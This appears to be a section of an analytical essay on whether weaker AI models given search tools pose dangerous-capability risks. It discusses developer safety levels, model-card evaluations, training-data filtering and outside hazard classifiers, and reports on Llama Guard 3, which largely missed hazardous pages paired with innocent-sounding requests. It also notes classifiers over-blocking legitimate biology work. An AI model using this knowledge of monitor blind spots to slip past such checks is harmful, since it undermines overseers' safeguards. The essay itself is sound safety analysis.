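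It is much weaker for long projects in the physical world, where one early mistake can ruin the whole project and may not show for days. In the laboratory trial, even strong models often led beginners to the wrong materials, and a weak model would have no reliable way to notice such errors. It is also weak for problems that nobody has yet solved or divided into steps, because the weak model would have to do the planning.

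Accidents, by contrast, are more likely when there are no quick tests. A weak system planning a year's supply of preserved vegetables might use code to calculate every quantity of vinegar correctly, and a cheap meter could confirm the acidity of each jar. But if the plan also includes raw garlic in plain oil, that jar could contain botulinum toxin and still look fine, so the mistake might go unnoticed until someone falls ill.

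## Safeguards for weaker models and hazard checks placed outside them

Contaminated garlic oil looks fine, so the cook's safety depends on something recognising the hazard before anyone eats the oil. Developers and legislators generally require fewer safeguards for weaker models, for reasons that overlap with the ignorance argument.

### Lighter rules for weaker models

Anthropic sets safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), with stricter measures for more capable models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, the company released this small, fast model under the second level, although the larger Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 needed the third. The third level is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use biological weapons. Because Haiku was small, Anthropic ran only "rule-out" tests, which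 aim to confirm that a model is well below a given level.

These tests measured what the model could do, not how it reacted to dangerous requests, so they support an inability argument as well as the ignorance argument. Anthropic tested several versions, including some without the usual training to refuse, and reported results for the highest-scoring one. Overall, Haiku performed much like Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released under the second level five months earlier, but some individual scores differed widely. Haiku scored 0.76 on one long virology exercise, where Sonnet 4 scored 0.60, and 0.17 on another, where Sonnet 4 scored 0.58.

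Anthropic also tested Haiku less thoroughly because it expected the model to be weak. All the tests were automated, with no human trials or expert red-teaming. Anthropic skipped the government testing it had arranged for earlier models because it didn't consider Haiku a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time). In the software tests, Haiku had to fix real faults in code, and it solved about 37 per cent of them, against a threshold of 50 per cent. For biology, the Haiku card gives scores without stating whether the model could search the web, and refers readers to the Sonnet 4.5 card for the methods. The Haiku card alone doesn't show whether the tests ruled out serious help from the model with a search tool or only without one.

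OpenAI did test with tools before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Because anyone can download and retrain an open model, and its developer can't take it back, OpenAI imitated a well-funded attacker, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. It trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology version could browse the web, and the hacking version could use a computer with standard security tools. Neither reached "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. The biology version was good at answering questions but worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, which fits the earlier conclusion that troubleshooting takes more understanding than relaying information.

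The tests probably did not use the best possible tools. Outside reviewers recommended stronger scaffolding for all of them, but OpenAI declined because it expected little gain. Yet the model card describes the hacking scores as likely lower bounds, since better scaffolding could raise them substantially. The software around a released model keeps improving, so a test with the tools of 2025 may understate what the same model can do in an agent built a year later.

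California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds don't depend on a model's abilities, so connecting a small model to a search engine doesn't change how the law treats it. Legislators had a sensible reason for this, because computation and revenue are much easier to measure than danger, and a size limit spares small companies the paperwork. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can also designate smaller models, using criteria that include the tools a model has access to.

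### Weak compared with what?

Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, the successor to Haiku 4.5, a year after that model. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it treats Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons. That is close to the level it had ruled out for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 is still the small model of its family and well behind the best models, but it now has the same automated filters against such misuse as the larger Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

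Anthropic again used only automated tests, because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier. Light testing matters less here, since the company assumed that the model had reached the threshold and added the safeguards. For a higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, it concluded that Haiku 5.5 fell short partly because stronger models had. This reasoning is usually sound, but a weaker model can still do better at particular tasks. On one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it struggled to use the predictions to design anything. The summary doesn't mention whether the model had tools in the biology tests.

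Haiku 5.5 did have tools in two tests of refusal. As a coding agent, it refused 84.3 per cent of harmful requests, against 66.6 per cent for Haiku 4.5. With control of a computer, it refused 82.6 per cent, up from 58.9 per cent for Haiku 4.5. The much more capable Opus 5.5 refused slightly less often than Haiku 5.5 in both tests, so greater ability didn't bring more refusals.

Haiku 5.5 also costs about 75 per cent less to run than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), which recommends it as a subagent that does parts of coding jobs for Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. A subagent may receive only a fragment of the task, and the low price makes repeated attempts affordable. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5 is also better than its predecessor at finding security vulnerabilities.

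Much smaller models have improved too. When Phan and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best score on the full set was 8 per cent. About seven months later, gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, scored 10.9 per cent without tools. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the test included only questions that leading models of the time had got wrong. Still, a model considered weak in 2026 can easily outperform a strong model from 2024.

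Larger open models can follow closely behind closed ones, whose weights stay with their developers. According to the gpt-oss model card, gpt-oss-120b came close to OpenAI's closed model o4-mini on tests of reasoning, coding and tool use, less than four months after o4-mini's release. The stronger o3, released at the same time as o4-mini, still scored highest on four of the five biology tests.

If open models keep following this closely, they will reach any given level of danger not long after the closed ones do. A model can therefore become dangerous while always trailing the best one, so calling it "weak" supports the claim that it is harmless only if "weak" means below a fixed level of ability. Anthropic's thresholds and OpenAI's "High" are attempts to define such levels.

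OpenAI also justified the release of gpt-oss-120b by comparing it with existing open models. On most biology tests, at least one of them came close to the specially trained version of gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to advance what open models could do. In at least one of these tests, the other models had no browsing or special training, so the comparison probably understated their abilities, which strengthens OpenAI's case. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could release a model slightly more capable than the last, and models could eventually pass any fixed threshold even though no single release looked significant.

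A weaker model gives little uplift to someone who can use a stronger one. But closed models tend to have filters that block some requests, while someone who downloads an open model can run it without them.

### Ignorance produced on purpose

Some developers deliberately make models weaker in one dangerous subject. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the training data, especially on hazardous biology. But it later trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, and that version did well on questions about biological threats when given a web browser. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the filter weakened the model, or how much of that loss the extra training and the browser made up for.

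O'Brien and colleagues did have such a comparison, and filtering reduced their models' scores on questions about biological threats to about chance. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming, than for a specialised branch of biology, which is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns.

Filtering may also weaken hazard recognition. Premise 2 relied on the idea that texts which teach a dangerous subject also mention its dangers, so a filter that removes those texts also removes the warnings. A search tool could then restore the model's access to the methods without restoring its ability to recognise what they were for.

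### Recognition from outside the model

If a search tool can supply knowledge that a model lacks, other software can recognise hazards that the model misses. This is probably the best defence a developer can give for releasing a weak model with tools. The system needs to recognise the hazard, but it doesn't matter which part does.

The most common arrangement is a separate classifier that screens requests or answers. It has to know about dangers but needn't be good at anything else, so it could judge hazards better than the assistant it protects. In the cook's case, even a simple rule that flagged recipes combining raw garlic, oil and room temperature would catch the mistake. Haiku 5.5 has such a classifier for chemical and biological weapons.

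Classifiers also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on one of its strongest models by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar problem in cybersecurity, where the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce false positives. A cautious filter is especially hard to justify on a model that its developer believes is too weak to give much dangerous help.

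A classifier also protects people only where someone runs it. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that developers may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its products. Someone who downloads a model to cause harm has no reason to add them, unlike a company building a recipe assistant.

Software can also check each page the search engine returns before the model reads it. This catches an unsafe recipe even if the cook asked innocently, provided that the software recognises the recipe as unsafe.

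The provider of a specialist tool can also screen requests, whichever model sends them. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check the ordered sequences against known dangerous ones. This check works even for an open model with no other safeguards, because the model can't make the DNA itself. Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone get past such screening, and Haiku 4.5 did not reliably meet one of the test's five criteria. But a tool provider sees only the part of the job that involves its tool. Software that predicts bacterial growth would give a prediction for *Listeria* in garlic oil without mentioning botulism, unless its makers had added a warning.

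Finally, a search tool can return warnings along with the facts. If a system for cooks attached a government safety page to every result about preserving food, even an assistant that had never learned about botulism could repeat the warning. This would work well for preventing accidents, but it is a poor defence against deliberate misuse, since Nawal and colleagues found that pages opposing a harmful request made most of the models they tested more likely to comply with it.

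### How much one guard model caught

Nawal and colleagues also tested several outside checks using Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They first gave it 1,498 web pages without the requests that had led to them. It flagged about a quarter of all the pages, including 39.4 per cent of the 315 directly enabling pages, which provided what a harmful request asked for, and 18.8 per cent of the pages that opposed the request.

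Some of the flags had little to do with dangerous knowledge. The guard's top category for each kind of page was intellectual property, probably because some of the requests were for copyrighted text. Not all the missed pages were dangerous in themselves, either. Another model had judged them by how well they served a particular request, and ordinary reference material can serve a harmful request.

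The researchers then built a guard that checked the request and the page together. They tested it on 577 pairs, each combining a harmful request with a page that either strongly opposed or directly enabled it. They also tested the same pages with a neutral request that showed no harmful intent. The table shows the percentage that the guard flagged.

| What the guard saw | With the harmful request | With a neutral request |
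|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 97.1 | 0.0 |
| Page alone | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| Request and page together | 86.1 | 35.0 |

The guard caught 86.1 per cent of the pairs when it saw the harmful request with the page, compared with 97.1 per cent when it saw the request alone. It flagged none of the 488 harmless control pairs. Adding a neutral request also lowered detection, from 45.6 per cent of pages shown alone to 35.0 per cent, perhaps because the innocent wording made the pages seem safer. Even among the directly enabling pages, the guard missed 57.8 per cent when the neutral request was included.

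Whether the guard flagged a page also depended on how the researchers presented it. It flagged 124 of the 315 directly enabling pages in the first test and 53.7 per cent of 296 such pages, or about 159, in the second. Leaving out some pages can't have raised the number flagged, so the difference probably comes from the format in which the guard received them. A filter whose results change with the format is a weak basis for a precise safety claim, although the guard left many pages unflagged in both tests.

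A third check screened the model's answer together with the harmful request. When the model had fetched a page, this filter cut the share of answers that complied at least partly from 46.4 to 5.1 per cent. Its false-positive rate in these cases was 21 to 25 per cent, compared with 7 to 9 per cent when no page was involved. Checking answers has an advantage over checking pages, because the user will act on the answer. But every test included an openly harmful request, so the results don't show how well the filter would work when only the answer was dangerous.

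### Checks that are themselves ignorant

Nawal and colleagues conclude that the combined check responds more to the request than to the retrieved evidence. Wu and colleagues varied the wording of requests and the danger behind them, and found that many models decide whether to refuse in much the same way. An outside check of this kind has the same weakness as those models. It would catch someone who announced a harmful purpose but miss the cook, whose question sounds harmless and whose recipe looks dangerous only to a reader who knows about botulism.

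Part of the problem may be that the guard knows too little biology. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored at or near the bottom on Shanghai AI Lab's two biology tests. Training a model to label text as safe or unsafe doesn't necessarily teach it the biology it would need to recognise a dangerous page. Nawal and colleagues tested only this guard, and a larger or more specialised one might do much better.

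A hazard check's failure to recognise hazards is never reassuring, because recognising them is its only job. A defender can argue that an assistant that knows too little to recognise a hazard also knows too little to give dangerous help, but this argument doesn't apply to a check, which gives no help at all. A check that can't recognise hazards lets everything through, and the lack of warnings may persuade a developer that the system is safe.

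A second check helps only if it catches hazards that the first one misses. Suppose an assistant and a separate classifier each miss 60 per cent of the hazards in some subject. If their misses are independent, 36 per cent of the hazards get past both. If they miss the same hazards, which is likely when one company builds both from the same model and data, 60 per cent can get past both. The classifier would then add no protection in the subject where the assistant most needs help.

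A developer could use a strong model to check a weak one, but running it on every reply would use up much of the money saved by choosing a cheap assistant. The usual compromise is a cheap filter that sends only suspicious cases to the strong model. The strong model then never sees the hazards that the filter misses, so the filter still limits which hazards the system can catch. Also sending the strong model a random sample of the cases the filter passed would at least help estimate how much the filter misses.

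A narrow check that contains the right knowledge avoids some of this overhead. A system can apply the garlic rule without understanding microbiology, because a food scientist used that understanding to write the rule. Rules like this work for hazards that somebody already knows about and can describe. They can't catch a hazard that experts haven't yet worked out, as was once the case with mirror life, or a harmful project whose parts all look ordinary.

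Developers should therefore test an outside check on hazards that take knowledge to recognise, as well as on openly harmful requests. For a kitchen assistant, the test would pair harmless questions with recipes that a food scientist has marked safe or unsafe, including some that differ only in whether the jar is refrigerated. A check that scores well on openly harmful requests but poorly on these recipes is responding to alarming language, so the assistant still needs a source of food-safety knowledge.
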